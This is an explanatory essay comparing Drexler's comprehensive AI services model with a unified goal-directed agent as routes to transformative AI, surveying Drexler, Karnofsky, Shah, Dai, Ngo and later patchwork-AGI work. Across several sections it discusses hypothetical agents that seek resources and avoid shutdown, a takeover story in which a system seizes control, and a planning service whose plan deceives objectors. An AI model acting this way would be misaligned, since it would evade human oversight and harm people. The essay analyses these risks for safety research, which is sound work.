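# Whether AI services or a unified agent will reach transformative capability first

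## The question and its terms

Researchers disagree about whether a growing collection of AI services or a unified agent will first reach transformative capability, meaning ability great enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. An AI service does a particular job, such as translating a book or designing a circuit, and then stops. A unified agent is a single integrated system with broad abilities that pursues long-term goals across many domains. Eric Drexler (2019) made the case for services in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and much of the later writing on the subject responds to Drexler. The order matters because people can use powerful services, if those come first, to test, watch and contain any agent that follows, whereas they will have only weaker tools if the agent comes first.

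### From one mind to many services

Drexler was arguing against an older picture of advanced AI as one goal-seeking mind. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including the design of better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea at length in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had in mind an agent that selects whatever actions best serve its goal. Nearly any open-ended goal is easier to reach with more resources, more intelligence and no off switch, so such an agent would tend to seek all three, even if its designers had only asked it to make paper clips.

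Two years before that book, Holden Karnofsky asked whether advanced AI needs to be an agent. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on making superintelligent agents safe. One passage, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, contrasts an agent with a "tool" such as Google Maps. Both use a data set to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to the user. Karnofsky thought that tools should be the default expectation because programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered that a planner powerful enough to be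 useful would contain much of the same machinery as an agent and many of the same hazards, and that plenty of ordinary software already acts without asking anyone. The owner of a good tool can also turn it into an agent by replacing the display step with an execution step.

That exchange concerned the design of a single system. Drexler, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute alongside Bostrom, looked instead at everything that AI research and development produces. Developers at the time trained each system for a particular task, such as recognising faces or transcribing speech. Drexler projected this practice forward, task by task, to a superhuman level, without adding a central mind to run things. Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, summed up the proposal by asking, "what if future AI looks a lot like current AI, but better?" He also thought one could more or less reconstruct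 Drexler's thesis by combining the tool idea with the economist Robin Hanson's expectation of an ecosystem of many AIs.

### What a service is

An AI service is an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) condensed Drexler's definition to this wording. The bounds distinguish a service from Bostrom's agent. Because a service's task ends, planning past the deadline or gathering more computing power than the task needs is wasted effort.

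None of this limits how much a service knows. Drexler's standard example is translation. A system translates chemistry textbooks better if it knows chemistry, and one that translates novels needs to understand history and human motives, so the best possible translation system would know more about the world than any person does. It would be superintelligent, but it would only turn one string of characters into another, over and over. "Is that an agent? I think not," said Drexler (2018) in a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*.

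Translation is an easy case, though, because the task plainly ends with the output, and planning is harder. In a comment on Shah's summary, Wei Dai imagined someone asking a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service would stop on time and within budget, but its plan could still involve deceiving people who might object. Shah agreed that the plan could contain dangerous steps and felt they would be easier to deal with there than inside an agent, but could not really say why. The bounds therefore describe how a service runs and leave open what happens once somebody acts on the result.

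A service can also be an agent in the usual technical sense. In the 2018 talk, Drexler was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, plans, and interacts with the world. A self-driving car fits this description, and it is also a service, since it has a trip to complete. Drexler distinguished such systems from the "AGI agent" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), a distinct, goal-directed system that contains most of the capacity for AI development and uses it to transform itself. "Unified agent" is a slightly wider term, because a system could pursue long-term goals across many domains without rewriting its own code.

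### Why "comprehensive" does the work of "general"

Comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, is Drexler's model of a collection of AI services that can together perform any task. A translation system cannot design a rocket, and however many such specialized systems developers build, they will leave some task uncovered. Drexler therefore included a service that develops new services.

If a client asks for something that no existing service can do, the development service works out what the client wants and asks about anything unclear. It then trains a new system or assembles one from existing services, tests it and releases it. From then on, the collection can do the task. On this account, general intelligence is an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and the collection has that ability even though no single service can do everything. This is why Drexler says that the C in CAIS "does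 the work of the G in AGI". Drexler (2025) later restated this idea in *The Resource Frame*, describing intelligence as a resource, a pool of capabilities that people can shape, combine and direct.

Much depends on how good the development service can get. Dai asked how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be, when there are few past cases to train on and they generalise poorly. A general-purpose reasoner might manage it, but people could also use that reasoner in place of many narrower services, and Dai thought the world would by then have moved past CAIS. Shah had no detailed design and treated CAIS mainly as an extrapolation from the trend of AI taking on more and more complex tasks, which will probably continue. On Alexander's reading, Drexler would count even the general-purpose reasoner as a service and did not believe it would have to be an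 agent. The disagreement is therefore partly about words and partly about the factual question of whether developers can build a system that reasons about anything without giving it lasting goals of its own.

### What "unified" can mean

People who call an agent unified may mean that it is one trained model, that it is one continuously running process, or that it has one long-term goal. Software can have some of these properties without the others. The older picture did not distinguish them, perhaps because humans have a single brain, an uninterrupted life and, at least some of the time, lasting aims.

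A publishing house might license a general model, which is one trained network, such as a large language model, that people can use for many different tasks. Copies of the model translate novels, check contracts and draft replies to readers. Each copy stops when it finishes its job and keeps no record of it. The house has one trained model, no continuous process and no long-term goal. An employee then sets up a program that monitors the mailbox continuously and passes each letter to a fresh copy. The house now has a continuous process, but the process has no goal beyond the next letter. Later, the directors order a five-year campaign to double the readership. A planning model from one company assigns tasks to specialised models from several others, each of which starts when a task comes up, reads the shared notes, acts and shuts down. The campaign has a long-term goal, but it uses many models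 and no single process runs from beginning to end.

In this example, most of the changes are to the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. The campaign is also a multi-agent system, in which several AI agents, often copies of one model, divide a job and exchange results. Such systems exist, and *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) describes a proliferation of systems in which some models direct more specialised ones.

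In 2019 few people in the debate had pictured one network doing so many jobs. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique from more than four years later, faults the original report for neglecting foundation models (another name for general models) and leaving readers to picture developers training a model from scratch for every task in the economy. Using one network for many tasks complicates the distinction between modular and integrated systems. A modular system has distinct parts with defined roles and defined channels between them. In an integrated system the parts share information freely and developers shape them together, often by end-to-end training, which means training the whole system on the final result instead of building and training its parts separately. A catalogue of services that all call the same network is modular at the level of the services but integrated inside the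 network, so anyone who asks which design wins has to say at what level.

The long-term goal matters most for safety. Drexler linked the pursuit of self-preservation and resources to final goals of indefinite scope about the indefinite future, and his argument does not depend on the number of networks or on how long a process runs. A shared network raises a different concern because the same flaw could appear in every service at once.

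### First to what?

Answering the question also requires a threshold for transformative capability. Three are in common use: economic transformation, the automation of AI research, and a system that far outperforms humans at nearly everything.

By definition, AI capability is transformative once it transforms the economy. Adoption therefore matters as much as ability, since a hospital or a court has to reorganise its work before AI changes what it produces. Services could reach this threshold piece by piece, without a launch day. Drexler described their spread as "asymptotic", though he admitted in the 2018 talk that he was abusing the term. He meant that their scope and skill keep growing and the collection is never complete.

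AI research automation, the use of AI to do the work of developing AI, is a much narrower target, and it can speed up further AI progress. Drexler divided the work into loosely coupled technical tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips, and argued that none of them requires universal competence. AI could take over all of this work while most of the economy stayed the same.

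Good and Bostrom had in mind a system far above humans at nearly everything. If the definition admits only a single system, a collection of services can never qualify, whatever it can do. Drexler made a related objection, that the standard definitions confuse learning with competence. We call a child intelligent for what it can learn and an expert intelligent for what they can already do. Machine learning developers routinely separate the two by training a system, freezing it and deploying it while learning continues elsewhere. For example, a fleet of self-driving cars can supply millions of miles of experience a day to a central development system without any car learning on the road. A collection of services organised this way might outperform people at everything even though no single component fits Good's description.

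These lines could be far apart. Many people expect general superintelligence soon after AI takes over AI research. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) calls this almost the default story of AI progress but rejects it, arguing that automating research and development is not sufficient for superintelligence.

If the thresholds for automating AI research and transforming the economy are far apart, services could reach one first and a unified agent the other. For example, coding and experiment-running services might automate AI research while the rest of the economy has hardly changed. Researchers could then use the extra speed to build a unified agent that transforms the economy before the services have had time to spread. Alternatively, if services are adopted quickly but the last steps of AI research still require human insight, services could transform the economy long before anyone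 builds a unified agent. Two forecasters could agree on every event in either scenario and still disagree about which came first if they use different thresholds.

### A map of the disagreement

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah (2019) diagrammed the beliefs that arguments about AI risk depend on. They defined AGI as a system, "not necessarily agentive", that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks, so AI services could qualify. Six of their hypotheses bear on whether services or a unified agent will come first.

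| Hypothesis | What it asks | What a "yes" favours |
|---|---|---|
| Agentive AGI? | Is the first AGI best modelled as a unitary, unbounded, goal-directed agent? | The agent first |
| Incentive for agentive AGI? | Do such agents have a worthwhile advantage over other broadly superintelligent systems? | An agent at some point, first or later |
| Modularity over integration? | With equal resources, is a collection of modular systems more competent than one integrated system? | Services |
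| Discontinuity to AGI? | Will capabilities grow explosively and discontinuously up to the first agentive AGI? | The agent first |
| Discontinuity from AGI? | Will they do so after it? | An agent that overtakes services |
| Recursive self improvement? | Is a system that improves itself more likely than distributed automation of AI research? | The agent |

The arrows in the diagram stand for flows of evidence, not logical implication, and a "yes" in the table likewise only shifts the odds.

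Cottier and Shah's question "Agentive AGI?" covers nearly all of what this report asks. They considered it a strong crux for whether a single mistake would be fatal in alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its overseers intend. Besides yes and no, they recorded a third response, which is to defer until somebody has a clearer notion of agency. That still seems reasonable, given how many things "unitary" can mean.

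Cottier and Shah treated the question "Modularity over integration?" as almost equivalent to a choice between specialised and general systems. Specialised systems benefit from focus, but it is harder to share information between them and to make sure that each part does what the whole requires. The human economy looks like evidence for specialisation, since almost nobody is self-sufficient, but Cottier and Shah pointed out that limited brain size may fully explain this. The two choices are now less equivalent, because developers can build a modular system from copies of one general model.

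A discontinuity is a sudden jump in capability well above the earlier trend. Progress can be fast without being discontinuous, as when a capability steadily doubles every month. Discontinuity also differs from takeoff speed, which is how fast AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Cottier and Shah thought a jump on the way to AGI would most likely come from a new algorithm, a new architecture or a large increase in computing resources, and a jump after AGI from AI that improves AI. They distinguished the two because the strategic situation differs, and complained that published work seldom did. A jump before AGI could put an agent ahead before services had spread. If the jump came later, services would already be in place, and the question would be whether they could keep up.

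Combining the answers gives three main positions. Drexler answers no to "Agentive AGI?", sees little incentive to build such an agent, and expects modular systems to remain competitive. Those who expect a unified agent first answer yes to "Agentive AGI?", usually because they think that integrated systems will outperform modular ones or that capabilities will jump suddenly. Others think services will probably come first but still answer yes to "Incentive for agentive AGI?", so they expect agents to arrive later and then overtake services.

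## The case that AI services come first

Drexler bases his forecast on how people make AI. Better systems come from research and development, which consists of many tasks that developers can automate one at a time with specialised software. Each automated task makes further improvements easier, including improvements to the developers' own tools. On this view, very capable services will appear before a unified agent does, whether or not anyone ever builds one.

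### Automating AI development piece by piece

In his core argument, Drexler assumes that advances in AI will let people gradually automate and speed up every human task. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so it follows that these advances will let people automate and speed up all of AI research.

This argument is valid, but it does little to settle which will come first. Anyone who expects a superintelligent agent already grants that machines will one day do everything a researcher does. Drexler must also assume that research can be divided into loosely coupled tasks. But some essential part of it, such as deciding which line of work deserves years of effort, may require a grasp of the whole field. People, or a system much more like a general mind, would then have to do that part.

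In 2019 Drexler could point to early programs that tuned the settings of a training run, found better rules for adjusting a network's weights, and searched for better network layouts. People still had to define the range of options for each search, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come". He thought narrow automation would still speed up AI research, because many advances come from testing combinations of slightly new ideas. Over time, he expected people to move from implementing systems to describing what they want and judging the results.

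How much AI services can speed up research depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If services did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only ten times faster. The open-ended acceleration that Drexler describes requires services to keep taking over what people still do. AI companies now try to measure how quickly that is happening.

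Drexler also bases an argument about timing on the usual story about a unified agent, in which a system becomes good at improving AI, uses this ability to become good at everything else, and then seizes control. In this story, strong AI-development ability comes before the dangerous abilities. The system's developers will have trained and used weaker versions of it, and they will know how to use it for ordinary development work. At that stage they can upgrade the whole range of services, and building the ability into an autonomous agent is only one of their options.

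That reasoning assumes that AI can become skilled at AI development without becoming equally skilled at understanding the world. This assumption looked safer in 2019 than it does now, because language models learned programming, psychology and history at the same time from the same body of text. A gap may still open if developers focus training on coding and research and neglect other skills, but it would then depend on what they choose to train.

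### Recursive improvement without a self

Suppose a chip-design service produces a faster chip. A second service uses that chip to search through more neural network architectures and finds a better one. Developers use the new architecture to train a new chip-design service, test it, and retire the old service. AI has helped to improve AI, and the cycle can start again, although neither service has altered its own code. Machine tools improved in a similar way, as workshops used lathes to make parts for better lathes.

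Drexler calls this recursive technology improvement. A self-improving agent would instead contain the whole development process and also be its product. Either process could be very fast, but with separate programs, people can test each finished version before release and compare it with rivals. Drexler thinks people could stay in control without slowing the inner loop down, because new algorithms and components do not act on the world by themselves. Applications do, and they need guidance from clients, but finding out what clients want is part of developing an application anyway.

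Drexler still consistently distinguishes recursive improvement of AI from recursive self-improvement. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his recent essays, lists among their insights that recursive improvement looks "much more inevitable" than recursive self-improvement. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which synthesizes two years of those essays, Drexler says that AI can accelerate its own development without any breakthrough in self-improvement, and asks, "where is the self?"

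The argument relies on the distinction between learning and competence, which developers already separate when they freeze a trained system. Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who loses the ability to form long-term memories and so stops learning. Colleagues would still call the scientist intelligent. An AI system can likewise be extremely good at its job without being able to change itself.

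Shah accepted the distinction but thought it proved less than Drexler claimed. A system with frozen weights can still read, take notes and plan while it works. If a harmful plan required genetics, the system could learn genetics from textbooks, and its overseers would not have seen a failed attempt first. This objection is stronger now that scaffolds routinely give models memory and access to documents.

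### Why the competences should stay separate

Drexler expects broad abilities to come from coordinating narrow ones, as they do in companies. A firm that runs a chemical plant needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Different people can learn these subjects in parallel because each depends little on the others, and a manager who coordinates the specialists needs only a small part of what each one knows.

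Machines might not need to specialise in this way, so Cottier and Shah's point about limited brain size applies here. In emails that Shah published, Drexler argued that subjects such as celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct links because of the subjects themselves, regardless of the limits of the people who study them. Shah still suspected that human limits explained the pattern but did not know how to argue this further.

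One of Drexler's examples is a machine translation system from 2017. It passed fragments of sentences to a few small "expert" networks out of a pool of thousands. The experts all began with the same design and specialised during training in different aspects of grammar and meaning. The arrangement allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. Dividing the labour can therefore help even on what looks like a single task. But the experts were parts of one network that the researchers trained as a whole, so the example is equally good evidence that an integrated system can specialise internally.

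### Matching tasks to services

A large collection of services is useful only if each request reaches a service that can handle it. Drexler pictures a "task space" in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor. A broad service is a large tile, and gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can yet do.

He also suggests how developers might build such a thing. Neural networks already represent words, images and products as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and training places similar items close together. Developers could represent requests and services in the same space. The vector for a request would record whether it concerns vision or language, what subject it deals with, what form the answer should take and how quickly it has to arrive. One common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for a task *t* and a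 service *s* is

cos(*t*, *s*) = (*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| |*s*|)

For example, a request with the vector (3, 4) scores 24/25, or 0.96, against a service at (4, 3) and 0 against a service at (4, −3), so it goes to the first. Real systems use tens to thousands of dimensions. Two random vectors in such a space almost always score near zero, so a score well above zero is a good sign of a match.

When no existing service suits a task, a service that develops other services can be used to create one. An existing service that nearly fits may be a useful starting point, which developers can adapt with some extra training. If none is close enough to adapt, a metalearning system, which has learned how to train models for new tasks, can produce a new model. Drexler's next fallback is full AI research systems that search over architectures, training methods and data sets. Each fallback covers a wider range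 of tasks but costs more and takes longer the first time.

Drexler cites a fast lookup algorithm that could pick a hundred near neighbours out of more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and the Chinese company Alibaba used it to recommend products across billions of items and customers. Choosing a planner for a hospital reorganisation is much harder than matching a shopper to a pair of shoes, because there are few past cases to learn from and success is hard to score. Developers have since found a less elegant method, letting a language model read the request and decide which tools or other models to call. In 2023 Drexler called the task-space scheme relatively "flat" and thought that more stable patterns of delegation were closer to current developments.

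### A product design as a chain of services

Engineering design is a demanding test for the services model because a design system has to understand the world, make plans and talk to people, the same abilities that make an agent dangerous in the older picture. Drexler breaks the job into stages that separate services can handle. As an invented example, suppose a health charity wants a portable refrigerator for vaccines.

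1. A conversational service talks to the charity's staff, looks at their sketches and at earlier products, and writes an informal description of what they want.
2. A specification service turns the description into requirements, such as keeping the contents between 2 and 8 °C for five days without mains power, below a certain weight and price. The staff correct these until they are satisfied.
3. A generator proposes designs, a simulator predicts how each would perform, and a scoring service compares the predictions with the requirements, including unstated ones such as not leaking poisonous gas. The loop repeats until the designs are good enough or the budget runs out.
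4. A library service stores the reusable parts of the new designs for later projects.
5. Reviewing services screen the best candidates and compare them with competing designs. The charity picks one and orders it.
6. Reports from the field go to the developers, who use them to upgrade the design services.

Most of these stages would split further, since the methods for designing a circuit have little in common with those for designing an insulated box. No stage has to improve itself or steer the world towards some end. The simulator, for example, only has to predict a temperature curve. Drexler adds that human oversight is valuable here, because the purpose of the work is to give clients what they want.

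Design suits the argument unusually well, however, because materials, time and money are limited and the work ends when the client accepts a design. Running the charity's vaccination programme for ten years is different. During those years conditions change, plans go wrong, and someone has to keep the work directed at its purpose. Services can draft plans for the programme and revise them on request, but the direction has to come from the staff or from a further system that holds the goal, and the chain of services does not determine which.

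### The argument from complexity

Drexler thinks a unified agent is easier to describe than a large collection of services but not simpler to build, and that many people confuse the two. "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away," he writes. An agent that can do anything must be able to design aircraft, prove theorems and hold a conversation. If it also improves itself, it must contain the equivalent of an entire AI research programme. Comprehensive services need the same abilities, plus ways of coordinating them. But whoever builds the agent also has to fit everything into one autonomous system and give it goals that motivate all the useful tasks and nothing else.

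In the emails to Shah, Drexler anticipated the objection that an agent's abilities would work together more fluidly than separate services. He argued that services should be able to use whatever mechanism joins those abilities inside an agent. For instance, services could exchange vectors instead of words, and developers could jointly train services that often work together. Shah answered that each such step makes the collection more opaque, and that the safety advantages of services come from the clear boundaries between them.

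Building a unified agent requires developing its abilities and integrating them. Integration takes some effort or none, so the agent takes at least as much effort as the separate services. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that an ability takes as much effort to develop inside an integrated system as outside it. If training many abilities together saves more effort than integration adds, the agent takes less effort than the services and the conclusion fails.

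### No earlier, or later?

Wei Dai asked how much the argument proved even if it was sound. Shah had listed the parts of the 2019 report that seemed to support the claim that services come first. Dai found that most of them supported only the conclusion that an agent would come no earlier than services, and hardly any showed that it would come later. The exception was the claim about integration, and Dai saw no reason to think that integration would add much difficulty. Someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet so that they could call on other services as needed.

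People can use AI services to contain a unified agent only if the services arrive some time before it. If an agent needs everything that the services need, it cannot arrive first, but it could arrive only a couple of days after them.

Shah thought that Drexler would not count Dai's assembly as the relevant kind of agent, because nobody would have trained it as a whole towards a single goal, its direction would depend on what its owner asked the planner to do, and people could inspect the plan before it was carried out. Shah also saw a reason to expect a delay, since existing training methods produced systems that optimise over a limited period and it was unclear how to get very long-term planning out of them. Dai replied that it was equally unclear how to get many other things that comprehensive services require, and that the 2019 report already included strategic planners among the services.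 Shah eventually agreed that this was an important crux and that the arguments were not strong enough for everyone to accept Drexler's position.

Dai's objection holds up well. Drexler himself writes that services would lower the barriers to building an agent and that people will probably build one unless somebody prevents it. The more services speed up AI research, the less time it will take to solve any remaining technical problems. A long delay would therefore have to come mainly from people not wanting such agents, and Drexler supports that with a separate claim that they offer "no compelling value".

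### Drexler's own review in 2023

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. Four years later, with GPT-4 in wide use, Drexler commented on most of the report section by section. He thought its abstract model fitted events "quite well", though the technology had gone in a direction he had not anticipated.

Drexler judged that several predictions had held. Developers were using language models to generate training data for other models and to supply some of the feedback that human raters used to give, so AI was helping to develop AI without any model rewriting itself. Language models also separated learning from competence even more sharply than he had expected, since they acquired broad skills from text without practising them in the world. Developers were also combining different kinds of models into larger systems,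 as expected from the argument about narrow and broad competences.

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He saw this as a revision consistent with his argument. Developers still adapt general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions, and the models' generality makes this easier.

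Two other concessions weakened his case more. He wrote that language models suggest general agents "may be more directly accessible than previously thought", and that people seemed likely to develop them even though services had reduced their value. He also accepted that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut the argument from complexity, because they show how one system can hold a wide range of abilities. One long training run produced a translator, a programmer and a medical adviser together, so developers didn't have to build each one separately, and much of the work of combining them was already done.

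The argument still holds, in part because a language model alone has no continuous process or long-term goal. But a developer can add both by using a scaffold, and the result is close to the assembly Dai had described. Drexler's position on timing is therefore closer to Dai's in the review than it was in the report, although he still saw no good argument for preferring powerful unitary agents to organised groups of task-focused ones.

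Drexler was also grading his own forecasts, and some of them fit almost any outcome. For example, AI services would have grown in number by 2023 even if AI development were leading directly to a unified agent. His only comment on human oversight of very fast research was that the scenario had not yet occurred, and he skipped twelve sections, including the one on engineering design.

### Rebuilding the case around language models

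By 2025 Drexler had given the general model a job inside the collection of services. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* he treats generality as one speciality among others, that of understanding a request, keeping track of the context and directing specialists. The case for having specialists at all now rests partly on the cost of training. Training takes computation roughly in proportion to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) multiplied by the amount of training text. Developers get the best results when they increase the text in step with the parameters. The cost therefore grows with the square of the size:

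cost ∝ parameters × text ∝ parameters²

A model with 500 billion parameters is ten times as large as one with 50 billion, so it costs a hundred times as much to train. For the same money, a developer could train a hundred of the smaller models, which together would have ten times as many parameters as the large one. The developer could also train ten thousand models of 5 billion parameters each, which together would have a hundred times as many parameters as the large one.

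This counts only computation. A hundred small models may hold more information in total than the large one, even if none of them can solve a problem that needs it. Drexler also admits that results so far have been limited, because building a good specialist takes expert knowledge and coordinating many of them takes effort. He expects AI to reduce the need for both. One of his examples is Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. An AI agent helped to assemble the tools and data sources. Another example is NovelSeek, a multi-agent system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that develops training methods and network architectures for particular scientific tasks. Drexler proposes that "RSI", the usual abbreviation for recursive self-improvement, should stand for "Recursive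 Systems Improvement".

These systems show that orchestration works, but they are weaker evidence about which will arrive first, because the central language model interprets the request, plans the work and chooses the tools. If that model keeps improving, it may depend less on the specialists, or it may use them to do things that neither could do alone. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* is more guarded on this point than the 2019 report. In it, Drexler accepts that people may yet develop unified entities, and he describes the essays as an analysis of options, not a prediction.

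### General intelligence as a patchwork

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Distributional AGI Safety*, and credit Drexler as a precedent for their "patchwork AGI hypothesis". They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and suggest that it may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent takes the request and asks a second to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue and net income, a fourth runs code to analyse the trends, and the first writes up the results.

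The example is weaker than it looks, because the agents differ mainly in their tools. A developer could give one agent the search engine, the document reader and the code interpreter, and it might then do the whole job. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledged that the agents in a network may all be copies of one model. They also pointed to the uneven skills of individual models, most of which could not then complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a network has fewer gaps to fill in what one agent can do.

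Their economic argument does not depend on those gaps. A frontier model costs too much for most jobs, and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. Demand would then sustain many different agents, and routers that send each job to a suitable one. Tomašev and colleagues expect the pace to depend on how easily businesses can connect these agents. Shared communication standards for agents and tools would make the network denser, while high costs of reorganising work would keep it sparse.

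A patchwork of AI services might also arrive suddenly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that adding a better orchestrator to a network whose members already have most of the necessary skills could cause a jump in the whole network's ability. This possibility weakens the usual association between sudden jumps and a single agent. The jump might even go unnoticed, since there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general.

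Unlike Drexler's services, the patchwork might acquire aims of its own. Tomašev and colleagues compare it to a corporation, which can have aims that none of its employees has. The network might set the objectives itself and use people only for narrow expert or physical tasks. Such a network would support Drexler's claim that general ability can come from a collection, but it would lack the bounded purposes that made services attractive.

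Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and call the vision of a single self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy those accounts made possible. The difficulty is that individual brains could not grow much over those centuries, so organisation was nearly the only way forward, whereas AI developers can enlarge individual systems as well as groups of them.

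Their other evidence comes from inside single models. Evans and colleagues report that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, while working on hard problems, produce something like a debate, in which one voice questions what another has proposed. Training that rewarded only correct answers made these exchanges more common. When the researchers primed and amplified the exchanges, they found that the exchanges helped cause the models' greater accuracy. But people also argue with themselves and are still single agents, so internal debate does not show that a model is more than one agent.

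Evans and colleagues' picture of the future has the same ambiguity. They describe agents that copy themselves when a task becomes too complex, divide it among the copies and combine the results. They also mention OpenClaw, an open-source platform for building agents that keep running on a user's computer. An agent that keeps running and creates helpers as it needs them has many parts but may have a single purpose. It would fit a forecast of a unified agent about as well as it fits their account of intelligence as a society.

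## The case that a unified agent comes first

People who expect a unified agent to come first usually accept that AI services will be useful, but they doubt that a collection of services can reach the highest levels of ability as soon as a single system can. Richard Ngo, who had discussed the services model with Drexler over several months, set out this position in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought an agent-like AI with open-ended goals was the most likely candidate for the "first strongly superhuman AGI system". Strongly superhuman AGI is the highest of the three thresholds for transformative capability. Ngo found it plausible that services would transform the economy before then, and his forecast could still come true if they did.

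### The human precedent

Ngo starts from humans, the only general intelligence we know. Humans are individuals with open-ended goals, and they acquired their abilities, both as a species and in each lifetime, by interacting fairly freely with the world. Evolution produced human intelligence through trial and error over a vast number of designs, without a theory of intelligence. If AI developers progress in much the same way, through a partly random search with a lot of computing power, they may end up with something similar. In 2019 many researchers expected to reach superhuman AI by training agents in simulated worlds with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and the training algorithm strengthens those that earn a reward. Ngo pointed out that such agents would not have the bounds Drexler expects, even if people then used them as services.

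The precedent is only one case, and evolution selected for different things than AI developers do. Evolution favoured organisms that survived and reproduced, and lasting drives help greatly with both. AI developers keep the programs that make money or score well on benchmarks, and a program can do both without having goals about the future. Drexler says that engineering and biological evolution "differ profoundly". He accepts that human-like learning may be essential to general intelligence, but denies that human-like skills come with human-like goals. He also thinks that open-ended learning can produce skills for bounded tasks.

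The history of technology favours Drexler less clearly than it first seems to, because although nobody has ever built a unified agent, nobody has built a collection of tools that can do every human job either.

Later developments only partly fit Ngo's expectation. Developers first built AI with broad abilities by training networks to predict text, without placing an agent in a real or simulated world. They have since added much more reinforcement learning, so the route that produced human intelligence may still matter for the final steps to transformative capability.

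Ngo also suspected that researchers would be biased towards agents, because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals. This is a weaker consideration, because much of the history of AI consists of expert systems, theorem provers and image classifiers, whose builders did not need to imagine an individual with goals.

### Tasks that do not come apart

Drexler's model depends on dividing work among services, and Ngo doubted that much complex work divides so neatly. He gave the example of the essay he was writing, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on broad background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. Ngo could not see how several services would share the job of understanding an idea or, if one service did it alone, how it would work with another that wrote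 the essay.

Suppose one AI service sends a summary to a second service, which uses it to write a draft. Halfway through, the writing service finds two claims that seem to conflict, and the summary doesn't resolve them. It queries the first service, and the answer means the opening paragraph has to change. After enough of these exchanges, the two services are passing nearly everything back and forth, and keeping them separate only slows the work down.

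Ngo objected to the requirement that people specify, or at least understand, what each part of an advanced AI does and how it communicates with the others, not to the idea that such an AI will have parts. He expected designs that meet this requirement to lose to designs in which training determines the internal structure, since end-to-end training was already beating other approaches on fairly simple tasks. He thought people are not clever enough to work out the best structure themselves. Drexler cannot answer this objection by counting any useful piece of computation as a service, because each lobe of a human brain would then be a service, and a brain would be a collection of services with all the usual dangers of an agent.

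Drexler considers end-to-end training powerful but bounded in scope, and he accepts its use within a service. He argues that general ability covers many tasks, each with its own inputs and results, so developers do best to combine focused skills. On this view, writing an essay is a single task, and developers should train a single service to do it.

One language model can now read the sources, keep the context and write the essay, so Ngo was right that splitting the job would be a mistake. The model also stops when the essay is finished, which is all Drexler's definition of a service requires. Larger jobs are harder to reconcile with Drexler's view. Directing a research programme for five years also requires an overall impression that keeps changing, and a service that maintained one for that long would have much of what people mean by a unified agent.

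How strongly this favours an agent depends on how much valuable work resembles the essay rather than the vaccine refrigerator, which designers can specify, simulate and test in stages. Services could transform the economy while leaving the jobs that can't be divided to people, but they could not reach Ngo's threshold that way, because a strongly superhuman system has to do those jobs too.

### Shared faculties and quick learning

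Even when work can be divided into separate tasks, those tasks may require the same abilities. A lawyer, a nurse and an engineer all read, remember, explain themselves and judge whether a claim is plausible. Ngo argued that humans reuse most of their abilities for most of their tasks. If many services require similar abilities, developers would probably save effort by building them once, in a single system.

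Much of the discussion in 2019 assumed that building general AI services would bring poor returns compared with building specialised ones. In an online thread titled *EY seems to have interpreted AlphaGo Zero as strong evidence*, one participant thought the services model implied this, though possibly for economic reasons rather than because of the nature of intelligence. Developers have since found that general models repay the investment very well.

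Ngo then argued that a unified system would be even more useful if it could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to retrain it. He thought such a system would be the kind of AGI that people already worry about, rather than a service.

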